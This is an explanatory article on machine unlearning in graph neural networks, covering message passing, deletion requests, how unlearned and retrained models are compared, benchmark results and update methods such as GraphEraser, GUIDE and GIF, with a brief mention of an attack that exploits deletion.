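# Unlearning in graph neural networks and its use as a channel for attack

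## Graph neural networks and requests to delete data

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for records that are linked to each other, such as the users of a social network, the accounts in a payment system, or scientific papers that cite one another. It predicts something about a record from the data of that record and its neighbours. The links make the model useful, but they also make it harder to remove a record's influence. When a user closes an account and asks the company to erase their data, the model has already learned from that data, partly while being trained to make predictions about the user's friends.

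The company could train a new model without the user's data, but this takes too much computation when the model is large and requests keep arriving. Researchers have therefore developed graph unlearning methods, which correct the existing model with less computation. Attackers can exploit these corrections. In *Attack by Unlearning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) planted nodes in a training graph, requested their deletion, and found that the correction itself could badly damage the model's accuracy.

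### Graphs, layers and training

A graph consists of nodes and edges. In a social network, each account is a node and each friendship is an edge. Every node has features, a list of numbers that encode facts such as the account's age, its posts per day and the words in its posts. Some nodes also have a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Suppose the company that runs the network wants to know each user's main interest (sport, music or politics), but only a minority of users have stated theirs. The stated interests are the labels, and the model has to predict the rest. This task is called node classification, and nearly all experiments on unlearning in GNNs use it. GNNs are also used for link prediction, such as predicting whether two people will become friends, and for classifying whole graphs, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic.

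The usual test graphs are citation networks, which are much smaller than any commercial social network. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used three of them. Cora has 2,708 papers as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, 1,433 features per paper that record which words it contains, and seven subject classes. Citeseer has 3,327 papers and Pubmed 19,717. Kipf and Welling gave their model 20 labels per class, or 140 labeled papers on Cora, about 5% of the graph. *CUNO* (2026), which proposes a method for deleting many nodes at once, still uses the same three networks for its tests.

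A GNN computes its predictions in layers. In each layer every node gathers vectors (lists of numbers) from its neighbours and uses them to update its own, a procedure known as message passing. There are many variants. A simple one, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, describe among several, takes the average:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)} \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

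Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The sum and the fraction average the node's vector with those of its neighbours. The matrix $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all nodes share them. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, and commonly replaces negative values with zero. Without it, a stack of layers would reduce to one linear formula. Kipf and Welling's version differs only in the averaging. It divides each neighbour's contribution by a number that depends on how many links both nodes have, so a link from a very popular account counts for less.

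One layer mixes a node's vector with those of its direct neighbours. A second layer mixes the results, which carries information between nodes that are not directly linked. For example, suppose four users form a chain, Ana–Ben–Carla–Dev, and the only feature is posts per day, which is 2 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 9 for Carla. If the weight is 1, the nonlinearity changes nothing, since all the numbers are positive. After one layer, Ana's value is 3, the average of 2 and 4, and Ben's is 5, the average of 2, 4 and 9. After two layers, Ana's value is 4, the average of 3 and 5. Carla's 9 contributes 1.5 of that 4 through Ben, although Ana and Carla have no link. Dev's value would reach Ana only with a third layer.

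Within a single prediction, $k$ layers let a node affect only nodes up to $k$ steps away. Two layers are a common choice. Kipf and Welling used two by default, and Hamilton and colleagues reported high performance with two. Even with two layers, a user can affect predictions for up to 10,000 people if everyone has 100 friends.

After the last layer the model turns each node's vector into a probability for every class. Training consists of finding weights that make these probabilities agree with the known labels. For a labelled node, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A confident right answer (0.9) costs about 0.1, and a confident wrong one that leaves only 0.1 for the truth costs 2.3. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, $G$ for the graph, $V_L$ for the labelled nodes, $y_v$ for the label of node $v$ and $f_v(G;\theta)$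 for the model's prediction on it. The trained model is then

$$\theta_{\text{orig}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_v(G;\theta),\, y_v\big)$$

Training starts from random weights and takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a sum over labelled nodes only, but the prediction for each one also depends on its neighbours, most of which have no label. Unlabelled nodes therefore affect the weights too.

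How far they do depends on which parts of the graph the model uses during training. *Inductive Graph Unlearning* (Wang, Huai and Wang, 2023) separates two settings. In the transductive setting, training and test nodes belong to the same fixed graph. The test nodes take part in message passing throughout training, and only their labels are hidden. This setting applies when the company fills in missing interests among its present users. In the inductive setting, the test nodes and their edges are absent during training, as when the company trains the model in January and applies it to people who join in March.

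Wang and colleagues consider the inductive setting more common in production, where graphs keep growing. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack in the transductive setting, which suits the standard citation benchmarks, so their results apply most directly to models that are trained and make predictions on the same graph.

### What a request can remove

In a deletion request, someone asks the owner to remove part of the graph, called the forget set, from both the stored data and what the model has learned. Most papers cite privacy law as the motive. Owners also have their own reasons to delete data, and *GIF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong labels, outdated records and data that an attacker has tampered with.

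Node deletion removes a node, its features and all its edges. *Graph Unlearning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the first work on the problem for GNNs, gives the example of a social network user who revokes all their data, which means deleting both their profile and their social connections. Edge deletion removes a single edge but keeps both nodes and their features, as when a user wants to hide a relationship. Feature deletion removes a node's features but keeps the node and its edges.

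Wiping a node's features means choosing values to replace them, because a node that stays in the graph must have some features. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2022) sets the features to zero and drops the node's label, while *A Survey of Graph Unlearning* (Said, Tran and colleagues, 2023) allows zeros or ones. The choice matters because even a node whose features are all zero still counts in its neighbours' averages. If Carla's features become zero, Ben's first-layer value falls from 5 to 2; if Carla is removed from the graph, it falls to 3.

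Wang and colleagues call node deletion the hardest of these tasks and treat the other two as parts of it. An ordinary user can trigger node deletion by closing an account, and it is the kind of request that Zhang and colleagues study. *OpenGU* (2025), a benchmark that tests 16 unlearning algorithms on 37 datasets, covers all the request types and combines them with different prediction tasks.

### The retrained model as the standard

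What would it mean for a model to have forgotten Carla? The field's answer is a comparison. Delete the forget set $\Delta G$ from the graph, train again from scratch, and call the result the retrained model:

$$\theta_{\text{retrain}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus \Delta V} \ell\big(f_v(G \setminus \Delta G;\theta),\, y_v\big)$$

where $\Delta V$ is the set of deleted nodes. Unlearning is any procedure that starts from the trained weights $\theta_{\text{orig}}$, the graph and the request, and arrives at or near $\theta_{\text{retrain}}$, preferably at much lower cost. The standard looks back to the data and asks nothing about whether the model is any good. If the deleted nodes were useful, the retrained model will be worse than the original, and correct unlearning should reproduce that loss of accuracy.

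Training has random ingredients, beginning with the initial weights, so two honest retrainings on the same data give somewhat different models. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. In the version that Said and colleagues use, an unlearning procedure meets the standard with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[\theta_{\text{retrain}} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_{\text{un}} \in R] + \delta$$

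and the same holds with the two models exchanged, $\theta_{\text{un}}$ being the weights after unlearning. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Someone who inspects the weights would then have little to go on in telling whether the owner retrained or took the shortcut.

When both parameters are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Retraining the whole model is exact by definition. A scheme that trains separate models on separate pieces of the data, then retrains only the model whose piece held the deleted record, is also exact because the result is what the same scheme would have produced without that record. Approximate unlearning typically adjusts the weights directly, which is faster but leaves some difference from the retrained model.

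Approximate methods differ greatly in what they guarantee. Chien and colleagues prove a bound of the kind just given for simplified GNNs, and call methods with such a bound certified. Zhang and colleagues define the general task as making the unlearned weights approximately equal to the retrained weights, without bounding the difference. If a method has no proof, the difference has to be measured, and it may be much smaller for one request than for another.

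*CUNO* points out that several prominent methods report only the accuracy that remains after unlearning, without checking whether the model forgot anything. *Lethe* (2026), a benchmark for edge deletion, separately measures how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained one and whether an outsider can still recover the deleted edges from it. Even if the two models match exactly, an outsider may still be able to infer a deleted friendship, because friends tend to resemble each other.

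### Why links make deletion harder

When records are independent, as with unconnected photographs, the loss is a sum with one term per record, and each record appears only in its own term. Deleting a record therefore removes that term and, for any given weights, leaves the others unchanged.

On a graph the subtraction leaves a remainder. Wu and colleagues trace the trouble to an assumption built into the older methods, that removing one record leaves the predictions on all the others alone. Message passing breaks it. For fixed weights, write $\ell_v(G)$ for the loss of node $v$ on graph $G$, and let every sum run over labelled nodes. The loss on the reduced graph is

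$$L(G \setminus \Delta G) = L(G) - \sum_{v \in \Delta V} \ell_v(G) - \sum_{v \notin \Delta V} \big[\ell_v(G) - \ell_v(G \setminus \Delta G)\big]$$

The last sum, the remainder, covers the nodes that stay but whose predictions shift because a neighbour, or a neighbour's neighbour, has been removed. Chien and colleagues find the corresponding term in their own derivation and note that it vanishes when there are no message-passing steps, that is, when the model ignores the graph. They add that, with enough steps, removing one node or edge can alter the vectors of every node in the graph.

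Deleting an unlabelled node shows most clearly how GNNs differ from ordinary supervised learning, where an unlabelled record has no term in the loss and removing it changes nothing. In a transductive GNN, the node's features contribute to its neighbours' predictions throughout training, so retraining without it can produce a different model. An unlearning method based only on the loss of the deleted records would make no correction for this.

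The links also complicate exact methods. Splitting the data into separate pieces does little harm when the records are independent, but Chen and colleagues warn that splitting a graph at random destroys the structure the model learns from.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Researchers had agreed on some standard categories of attacks on machine learning before anyone studied deletion requests to GNNs. The definitions below follow NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and the graph versions come from Zhang and colleagues.

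In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that it makes a wrong prediction. On a graph, the attacker can alter the features or links around a node. On a social network, for example, they might befriend a few well-chosen accounts just before the model classifies their own.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes some of the training data, which in a graph means nodes and edges. The model learns from the corrupted graph and performs poorly from then on.

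A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that trains a model to give an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. The attacker generally needs to influence both the training data, to plant the trigger, and later inputs, to activate it.

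## How deleting a node or an edge changes predictions

If the model predicts a different interest for Ben after the company deletes Carla's account, there are two possible causes. The first is the graph route: Ben's prediction used Carla's features, which are now gone, so the model computes it from different numbers even if nobody has changed the weights. The second is the training route: Carla's data helped set the weights, and a model trained without her would have somewhat different ones.

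A retrained model reflects both. For a node $v$ that stays in the graph, the total change in its prediction splits into two parts:

$$f_v(G \setminus \Delta G;\theta_{\text{retrain}}) - f_v(G;\theta_{\text{orig}}) = \underbrace{f_v(G \setminus \Delta G;\theta_{\text{orig}}) - f_v(G;\theta_{\text{orig}})}_{\text{graph route}} + \underbrace{f_v(G \setminus \Delta G;\theta_{\text{retrain}}) - f_v(G \setminus \Delta G;\theta_{\text{orig}})}_{\text{training route}}$$

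The graph part takes little compute, because the owner only has to run the existing model on the smaller graph. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a node's influence this way, as the change in the same trained model's predictions when the node is removed. The training part takes a lot of compute because it depends on the retrained weights. Deleting a node changes those weights by removing the node's loss term, if it had one, and by shifting other nodes' vectors. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) treats this shift as an extension of edge deletion, which removes no loss term.

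### A prediction that changes and changes back

A model with one layer and one feature per node might average a node's feature with those of its neighbours, then predict class A if the average is above 0 and class B otherwise. Suppose a node has the feature −0.2 and its three neighbours have 0.9, −0.3 and −0.3. The average of the four numbers is 0.025, so the model predicts A.

After the first neighbour is deleted on request, the remaining three numbers average −0.267 and the prediction becomes B. The threshold is still 0, so the prediction changed through the graph route alone.

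The owner then retrains without the deleted neighbour, which had an unusually high value. Suppose this puts the threshold at −0.3. The average of −0.267 is now above the threshold, so the node returns to class A and the effects of the two routes cancel out.

If the owner had deleted the neighbour but kept the old threshold of 0, the prediction would have been B, which disagrees with the retrained model. If retraining had left the threshold at 0, B would have been correct. Unlearning therefore has to be judged by comparing the prediction with the retrained model's, not by whether the prediction changed.

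Likewise, only the part of an accuracy drop that exceeds what retraining would cause counts against the unlearning method or as damage from an attack.

### How far the graph route reaches

A two-layer model combines information from nodes up to two steps away, but a deletion can affect nodes three steps away. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Unlearning*, trace this to the way some models weight their links. In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), a link between two nodes that have $a$ and $b$ links has the weight $1/\sqrt{(a+1)(b+1)}$. Removing a node leaves its neighbours with fewer links, which changes the weights of their other links.

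In the chain Ana–Ben–Carla–Dev, Ana is three steps from Dev, so her features cannot reach him through two layers. Ben, who posts 4 times a day, contributes to Dev's value through Carla. With two layers and the other weights set to 1, his contribution is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3 \cdot 3}} \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3 \cdot 2}} \approx 0.54$. When Ana leaves, Ben has one link instead of two, and his contribution rises to $4 \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2 \cdot 3}} \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3 \cdot 2}} \approx 0.67$, which changes Dev's value. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much each neighbour should count and ignores the number of links, so removing Ana would not change Dev's value in a two-layer GAT.

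On dense graphs, even a small deletion request affects most nodes. Ding and colleagues removed 1% of the nodes from two graphs of Amazon products, Photo and Computers, in which edges join products that customers buy together. This affected over 70% of the remaining nodes in a two-layer model. Many of these effects are probably tiny. The affected nodes farthest from the deleted ones keep all their inputs, which are only reweighted, and Ding and colleagues expect these nodes to change least.

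### Comparing the unlearned and the retrained model

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test nodes for which the model predicts the right label. Researchers compute it for the unlearned and the retrained model and see whether the two numbers match. Jain, Kalvani and colleagues (2026), in *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?*, add three measures that compare the models directly. Fidelity is the share of test nodes on which they predict the same label:

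$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|V_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{v \in V_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_v^{\,\text{un}} = \hat{y}_v^{\,\text{retrain}}\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_v$ is the label a model predicts for node $v$, and the bracket is 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ. Output distance is the Euclidean distance between the two models' class scores for a node, averaged over the test nodes. It can reflect a loss of confidence that leaves the label unchanged. Parameter distance is $\lVert\theta_{\text{un}} - \theta_{\text{retrain}}\rVert_2$, the distance between the two models' weights. Jain and colleagues prove that close weights give close vectors in every layer, but two models with very different weights can also make the same predictions.

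Equal accuracy can hide a good deal of disagreement. Suppose there are 100 test nodes, and the retrained model is wrong on nodes 1 to 12 while the unlearned model is wrong on nodes 13 to 24. Both have an accuracy of 0.88, but they disagree on 24 nodes, so fidelity is only 0.76. In general, if the two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$\max(0,\; 1 - e_1 - e_2) \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |e_1 - e_2|$$

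*On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2022) states this bound in terms of disagreement, which is 1 minus fidelity. If both models have 95% accuracy, fidelity cannot fall below 0.90. If both have 41% accuracy, the bound allows fidelity as low as zero, because each model is wrong on most nodes and their errors can differ.

Even two models retrained from scratch on the same graph disagree on some nodes. Klabunde and Lemmerich trained 50 models on each of seven graphs, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy hardly varied, but pairs of GCNs disagreed on 1.6% of nodes on the most stable graph and 10.5% on the least stable. A fidelity of 0.95 may therefore be as close as a second retraining would come on one graph but fall short of that on another.

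Accuracy is an even weaker measure for edge deletion. *Lethe* reports a test in which models were retrained after 5%, 20% or 50% of the edges were removed. With half the edges gone, a GCN's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 88.1% on Photo and from 82.5% to 82.3% on the citation network DBLP. Most other architectures also lost less than five points. The node features, which often record the words in a text, are enough for most predictions. A model whose owner ignored a request to delete edges would therefore be nearly as accurate as a retrained one.

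### Results for random deletions

Jain and colleagues built their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, to find out when unlearning is a practical alternative to retraining. They considered 12 peer-reviewed methods, but their main comparison has results for only nine because they tested two methods with formal guarantees separately and a third ran out of memory on every graph.

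Jain and colleagues used seven graphs. Four were Cora, Citeseer, Photo and ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network with 169,343 papers. They used Reddit, a social network with 232,965 nodes and about 115 million edges, mainly to test speed. In the other two, Amazon-Ratings and Roman-Empire, linked nodes often have different labels, so a node's neighbours are a poor guide to its class. The standard test deletes a random 10% of the nodes from a GCN's training data, and they repeated each experiment five times.

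The table shows their results for six methods on two of the graphs. GIF, IDEA and ETR calculate a correction to the weights, while MEGU, Cognac and GNNDelete get one by training further.

| Model | Cora: accuracy | Cora: fidelity | Roman-Empire: accuracy | Roman-Empire: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | – | 0.41 | – |
| Retrained | 0.88 | – | 0.41 | – |
| MEGU | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
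| GIF | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| IDEA | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Cognac | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| ETR | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| GNNDelete | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

On Cora, ETR comes within a point of the retrained model's accuracy and Cognac falls four points short, but Cognac agrees with the retrained model slightly more often. Accuracy and agreement diverge much more on Roman-Empire, where IDEA is seven points more accurate than the retrained model but disagrees with it on 47% of the nodes. That is a poor unlearning result, even if the higher accuracy may be useful, because retraining would have produced a different model.

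Stable accuracy after unlearning can be a warning sign. On Citeseer, retraining lowered accuracy from 0.77 to 0.73, while MEGU and IDEA stayed at 0.77 and GIF at 0.76. The fidelity of these three methods was between 0.82 and 0.85. Their higher accuracy than the retrained model suggests that they corrected too little.

Another method, Projector, has the highest fidelity in the benchmark, between 0.98 and 1.00. Jain and colleagues caution against comparing it with the other methods, because it works only on its own linear GNN and they compared it with a retrained version of that model. On Cora, the linear GNN has an accuracy of 0.84, against 0.88 for the retrained GCN.

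Output distance shows differences between methods that fidelity does not. GIF and IDEA have almost the same fidelity on Cora, but their output distances are 3.6 and 18.0. IDEA mostly predicts the same labels as the retrained model, but with very different confidence. Parameter distance is much less useful. On Roman-Empire it is 1.40 for MEGU, GIF and IDEA, although MEGU's fidelity is about 30 points higher than the other two methods'. The three distances probably match because the original and retrained models ended training with quite different weights, and the methods' corrections are small compared with this gap.

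It is not entirely clear what the benchmark deletes. In Jain and colleagues' formal definition, a deleted node leaves the training set and loses its label, but its edges and features stay in the graph. If the experiments follow this definition, deletion affects predictions only through training, not through the graph. That would be a narrower task than deleting an account with all its connections. Elsewhere, however, Jain and colleagues explain their results by the loss of well-connected nodes from message passing, which only makes sense if the edges are deleted too.

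### Hubs, single classes and very large requests

Most evaluations choose the deleted nodes at random. Real requests may be more selective, and an attacker's certainly would be. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the 10% deletion on Cora, choosing nodes with many links, nodes with few, or nodes from a single class. The table gives the fidelity of the unlearned model in each case.

| Method | Random | Few links | Many links | Largest class | Second-largest class |
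|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGU | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| GIF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| IDEA | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Cognac | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GraphEraser | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| GNNDelete | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Well-connected nodes (hubs) are harder for most methods to unlearn, and GNNDelete falls to 0.69 on them. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the many neighbours whose vectors change when a hub is deleted. MEGU, however, does slightly better on hubs than on random nodes.

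The results for single classes are less obvious. Cora's largest class is twice the size of the next, and it remains dominant after losing some of its nodes. Jain and colleagues' explanation is that the second-largest class is big enough to shape the model but too small to absorb the loss. Deleting it lowers the fidelity of GraphEraser, which trains separate models on pieces of the graph, by 14 points.

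These figures come from one small graph, and Jain and colleagues report the spread between runs only for random deletions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger drops do show that a method can pass a test that deletes random nodes and fail one in which someone chooses the nodes. None of the deleted nodes were designed to cause harm when removed, unlike those in the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

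Jain and colleagues also tried larger deletion requests on Cora. When they deleted 80% of the training nodes, the retrained model's accuracy fell below 0.2, but the accuracy of MEGU, GIF and IDEA barely changed. The fidelity of these three methods fell and their output distance grew. This follows from the bound above, because a model with accuracy near 0.88 and one with accuracy of 0.2 can agree on at most 32% of the nodes. Jain and colleagues read the result as a sign of unfaithful forgetting, meaning that the unlearned models still predict well because they have kept much of what they learned from the deleted nodes.

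The collapse of the retrained model is surprising, though, because GNNs usually need few labels. Klabunde and Lemmerich trained GCNs on 20 labelled nodes per class and reached 91% accuracy on Photo, using 160 labels among about 7,500 nodes. A shortage of labels alone is therefore unlikely to explain an accuracy below 0.2 on Cora, and some of the fall may come from the way the benchmark retrained its models. The experiment is good evidence that the unlearned models did not match the retrained one, but weaker evidence of how large the gap would be in practice.

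### Over-forgetting

An unlearning method can also correct too much. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced the term over-forgetting for this problem in *Unlink to Unlearn*, which studies edge deletion in link prediction, where a model estimates the probability that two nodes are linked. When they used GNNDelete to unlearn 5% of the edges in a graph, predictions became worse for 92.4% of the edges that were supposed to stay. When they retrained the model instead, most of these predictions hardly changed.

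Tan and colleagues measure over-forgetting by taking the probability that the unlearned model gives each retained edge and subtracting the probability that the retrained model gives it. A negative average means the method has removed more than the request called for.

Tan and colleagues attribute GNNDelete's loss of performance to the target it sets for deleted edges. The method adjusts the vectors of the two endpoints until the pair looks like two random nodes. Two people who hide their friendship still have the same age, town and hobbies as before, and a retrained model would still give them similar vectors. Forcing the vectors apart makes them less accurate, and message passing carries the error to the neighbours. GNNDelete has a second objective meant to protect the neighbourhood by holding its vectors near their original values, but Tan and colleagues found that this did not repair the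 damage. When they removed the random-pair target and kept only the protective objective, most of the lost performance came back.

The results are given as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a real link above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. With a GCN on the citation network CoraFull, the retrained model scored 0.967, GNNDelete 0.922 and GIF 0.964. Gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the deleted data, scored 0.563. With a GIN, which sums the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, GIF dropped to 0.742 on the same graph, while retraining scored 0.961.

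Tan and colleagues' own method, UtU, removes the edges from the graph but leaves the weights unchanged. It therefore removes the edges' direct effect on predictions, but not the effect they had through training. Its AUC differed from that of the retrained model by 0.001 on average. Tan and colleagues conclude that removing a small number of edges may have little influence on the weights.

*Lethe* reports similar results for node classification. After 5% of Photo's edges were deleted, UtU was 91.0% accurate and the retrained model 90.3%. Attacks that try to identify the deleted links succeeded exactly as often against UtU as against the original model. On most of the graphs, they succeeded about as often against the retrained model, so leaving the weights unchanged, as UtU does, made little difference to privacy by this measure.

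Leaving the weights unchanged seems to work less well for nodes, whose deletion also removes features and labels. Ding and colleagues deleted 5% of the nodes from Cora and measured 84.2% for UtU with a GCN, against 86.1% for the retrained model. On Photo, the figures were 89.5% and 91.8%.

GNNDelete's failures are often much more severe than the over-forgetting in Tan and colleagues' experiments. *Lethe* reports an accuracy of 34.6% for GNNDelete on Photo after edge deletion, and Jain and colleagues measured 26% after deleting 10% of the edges. The two benchmarks share an author, Sayan Ranu, so they are not fully independent. The settings appear to matter too. Jain and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, whereas Ding and colleagues tuned theirs and measured 90.6% for GNNDelete after removing 1% of Photo's nodes. Jain and colleagues measured only 34% after node deletion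 on the same graph, but they deleted ten times as many nodes, so tuning may explain only part of the difference.

None of these collapses involved an attacker. An experiment to show that planted nodes cause damage therefore needs a control that runs the same unlearning method, with the same settings, on an ordinary deletion request of the same size.

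## How unlearning methods update the model

An unlearning method approximates the model that retraining without the deleted data would produce. Because the owner never sees that model, each method relies on some assumption about it, and the updated model can differ greatly from the retrained one when the assumption fails.

Most of the methods in use are several years old. GraphEraser dates from 2021; GUIDE, GIF, GNNDelete and Projector from 2023; and MEGU and IDEA from 2024. Jain and colleagues still compared all seven in their 2026 benchmark. In *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared a new method mainly with GIF and MEGU.

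### Retraining one part of the model

GraphEraser and GUIDE follow SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a scheme other researchers designed for images and text. The owner splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions. When records are deleted, the owner retrains only the models whose shards held them.

On a graph, shards should keep linked nodes together. They should also be similar in size, because a deleted node is more likely to belong to a large shard, and large shards take longest to retrain. Label propagation, a standard grouping algorithm, assigns each node to a random group, then repeatedly moves it to the group most of its neighbours belong to. When Chen and colleagues ran it on Cora's 2,166 training nodes, the largest group had 113 nodes and the smallest had 2.

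GraphEraser adds a size limit to this algorithm. It first assigns nodes to shards at random. For each node, it counts the neighbours in every shard, then sorts all the node–shard pairs by this count. It moves nodes in that order, skips any shard that is already full, and repeats the procedure for up to 30 rounds. With 20 shards on Cora, the limit is 109 nodes per shard. GraphEraser uses this version for GCNs. For other architectures, it takes each node's vector from a GNN trained on the graph and groups nodes with similar vectors under the same size limit.

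To classify a node, GraphEraser sends it and its neighbourhood to all $m$ shard models and takes a weighted average of their answers:

$$f(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\, f_i(v)$$

Here $f_i$ is the model for shard $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. GraphEraser learns these weights by minimising the loss of the combined prediction on a random sample of training nodes. Chen and colleagues found that a tenth of the nodes is enough. If someone deletes a node in the sample, the owner has to relearn the weights and retrain the shard's model.

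Wang and colleagues designed GUIDE for the inductive setting, where the test nodes are unavailable during training. Without them, a model trained on a shard with few examples of some class is weak, so GUIDE gives every shard the same mix of labels as the whole graph. If a class has 200 labelled nodes and there are 20 shards, each shard should get 10 of them. GUIDE also requires shards of equal size, and it looks for the split that cuts the fewest edges while meeting both constraints.

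Any split still cuts some edges, so GUIDE replaces the lost neighbours with stand-ins. It records how many links each node had before the split and adds a stand-in for every neighbour that is now in another shard. The stand-in's features can be zeros, a copy of the node's own features, or that copy multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. For example, if Ben posts 4 times a day, Carla posts 9 times, and they are in different shards, Ben's shard gets a stand-in for Carla with a posting rate of 0, 4, or a random value in between, depending on the option used. Stand-ins take part in message passing but are not included in the loss.

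GUIDE also weights the shard models differently, giving more weight to shards whose graphs are structurally similar to the test graph. It computes each similarity separately, so retraining one shard does not require new scores for the others.

Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues call their own methods approximate, because the owner retrains the shard without redoing the split. Carla's links helped decide which shard Ben joined, and he stays there after she leaves. In GUIDE, a stand-in for Carla may even remain in Ben's shard, since his recorded number of links does not depend on later changes in other shards. Jain and colleagues nevertheless credit both methods with a guarantee of exactness, provided the owner trains a separate GNN for each shard from the start. That is correct if one takes the split as given, but neither method reproduces a single GNN retrained on the whole remaining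 graph.

Chen and colleagues defend keeping the split because they read European data protection law as allowing the owner to keep the results of processing that was lawful at the time. A deleted node leaves an indirect trace in the split. The owner trains the new shard model in the ordinary way on the remaining data, and so does not have to guess how far to move the weights.

### Estimating the change from gradients and curvature

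Influence functions replace retraining with a single calculation. They come from robust statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model's parameters would change if one record were given slightly less weight. Wu and colleagues adapted them to GNNs in GIF, the graph influence function.

Write $L(\theta)$ for the loss on the original graph and $D(\theta)$ for the part of it that the deletion takes away. The retrained model minimises $L - D$, so the slope of that difference is zero there:

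$$\nabla L(\theta_{\text{retrain}}) - \nabla D(\theta_{\text{retrain}}) = 0$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. The owner does not know $\theta_{\text{retrain}}$, but does know $\theta_{\text{orig}}$, where training has brought $\nabla L$ to zero. Call the distance between the two $\Delta\theta$, and suppose that both gradients change along straight lines between them. Then

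$$(H - H_D)\,\Delta\theta \approx \nabla D(\theta_{\text{orig}})$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of $L$. It holds the curvatures, which describe how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. $H_D$ is the same matrix for $D$. If the request is small, $H_D$ is small compared with $H$, and dropping it gives the usual estimate:

$$\theta_{\text{un}} = \theta_{\text{orig}} + H^{-1}\,\nabla D(\theta_{\text{orig}})$$

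The gradient measures how strongly the deleted data pulled on the weights. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move, which is less where the loss is sharply curved and more where it is nearly flat.

GIF counts both the deleted records' own loss and the remainder that message passing causes:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{v \in \Delta V} \ell_v(G;\theta) + \sum_{v \in A} \big[\ell_v(G;\theta) - \ell_v(G \setminus \Delta G;\theta)\big]$$

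$A$ is the set of labelled nodes that stay in the graph but whose inputs change. To compute their terms, GIF runs the old model twice, with and without the forget set. If Carla has no label but Ben does, deleting her leaves the first sum empty, and GIF corrects the weights through Ben's term in the second sum. Deleting an edge also leaves the first sum empty, because it removes no nodes.

The method must decide which nodes belong to $A$. Ding and colleagues point out that existing methods use the same range for all architectures, although a deletion reaches one step farther in a GCN than in a GAT. Their method adjusts the range to the architecture, then drops most of the outermost nodes. It keeps an outermost node only if the change in its neighbours' link counts affects it more than removing a random neighbour would.

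To test whether the neighbour terms help, Wu and colleagues added edges to Cora that joined papers from different classes. These edges lowered the model's accuracy, and the researchers measured how much it recovered after unlearning them. On a GCN, GIF scored about 2% to 5% higher than the version without neighbour terms. They chose this test because a method that barely changes the weights can still score well on ordinary accuracy.

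The formula itself is too expensive to compute directly. A two-layer GCN for Cora with 16 numbers in each hidden vector has about 23,000 weights, so its Hessian has some 530 million entries, and the owner would have to invert it. GIF instead finds the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient by repeating a cheap step:

$$x_0 = \nabla D, \qquad x_j = \nabla D + x_{j-1} - H x_{j-1}$$

Software can compute $Hx$ without writing out the Hessian $H$. The sequence converges to $H^{-1}\nabla D$ if all the curvatures lie between 0 and 2. Curvatures can exceed 2 in practice, so GIF rescales $H$ by a coefficient $\lambda$.

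Wu and colleagues reported that GIF took 0.16 seconds to unlearn 5% of the edges from a GCN trained on Cora, while retraining took 6.33 seconds. Jain and colleagues found a much smaller saving for node deletion, 0.39 seconds against 0.65, mainly because their retraining was much faster. On the Reddit dataset, GIF ran out of memory, while retraining took about a minute and a half.

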